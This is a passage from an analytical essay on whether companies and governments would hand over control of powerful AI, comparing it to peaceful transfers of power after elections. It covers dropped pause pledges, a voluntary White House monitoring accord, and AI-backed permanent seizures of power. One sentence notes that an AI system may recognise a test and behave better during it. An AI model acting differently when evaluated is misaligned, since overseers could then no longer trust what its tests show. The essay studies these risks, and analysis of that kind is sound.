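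A pause probably costs a company money and delays its work, so by Spence's reasoning it is some evidence about the people who order it. But OpenAI only stopped using some of its power for a while. It decided when to stop and under what conditions to resume, and nobody else took control in the meantime.

Anthropic had gone further by pledging in advance to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival go ahead. Mowshowitz similarly reads the company's later filing as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

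A party that leaves office hands power to a rival bound by the same rule at the next election, whereas one company's pledge doesn't bind its competitors. This difference helps explain the dropped pledge. It also suggests that other companies and the public can't rely on a pledge that a company may withdraw when keeping it hurts its business.

The White House accord at least involved several companies at once. President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary agreement in September 2026 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models, to have an internal team and then an independent outsider check that the monitoring works, and to put a board committee in charge of the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the document is one page long and that Trump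 called the approach "self-policing". A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October.

Outside evaluators could help meet one of the requirements, a result that everyone can read. The accord does little to ensure this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies with equally risky models could receive very different reports. The reports go to the company's own board committee, which is responsible for getting the problems fixed. The accord provides for inspection, but nobody loses control of a model under it, however bad the report, so it has no equivalent of losing an election.

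Of these arrangements, only the boards' powers of appointment can take control away from the person who holds it. None of them combines a fixed date, a result the holder can't influence and a successor ready to take over. A president's control of government AI is already subject to scheduled elections because it ends with the office, but only if the systems are set up to obey whoever holds the office and not a particular person.

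### If one refusal could be final

Political parties got used to leaving office through hundreds of elections, and a country where elections broke down could usually try again later, as Germany did. A refusal to give up power might be permanent if it were backed by advanced AI. If so, no long record of peaceful handovers could build up in the cases that matter most, because the first refusal would prevent any later ones.

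The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose a country or company wanted to match the American record of 22 handovers as of 2020, and each handover carried a 5% risk of a permanent refusal to give up power. Its chance of completing all 22 would be about one in three. People would most likely find out that the arrangement was unsafe by losing everything it was meant to protect. Starting with weak AI systems lowers the risk, but the record then comes from conditions unlike those that will matter later.

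No American president's party had given up power before the Federalists did in 1801, so the conditions they faced mattered more than any habit. People designing a handover of powerful AI should therefore work on the requirements rather than wait for a tradition to form. But the conditions of 1801 included a weak federal army and militias under several governors, and AI could remove that sort of dispersed force.

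Engineers can also test parts of a handover separately, which nobody can do with an election. They can cancel a set of credentials and check whether any still work, or give an AI system thousands of orders from someone whose authority has just expired. After 22 successes and no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 13%. After 3,000, that upper limit falls to about 0.1%, provided that the tests resemble the real thing. That is a big assumption, because a system may recognise a test and behave better during it. Tests of a machine also provide no evidence about the person giving it orders. Still, such tests come closer to the understanding of causes that Laplace valued above a count of successes.

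Keeping any refusal from becoming final would be better still. In the worked example, a loser who could keep power for good complies as long as his chance of winning a fight stays below about 55%. If several companies, branches of government and countries have comparable AI, and nobody can run all of it alone, a holder who refuses to leave can still be beaten. Some refusals would then fail, as Trump's did in 2020–21, and people could learn from them. Davidson et al. proposed sharing the most capable systems among several parties for a similar reason.

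The more organisations have powerful AI, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it or let somebody steal it. If a government limited its own AI systems so that no president could rely on them to stay in office, it might also fall behind a foreign government that did not.
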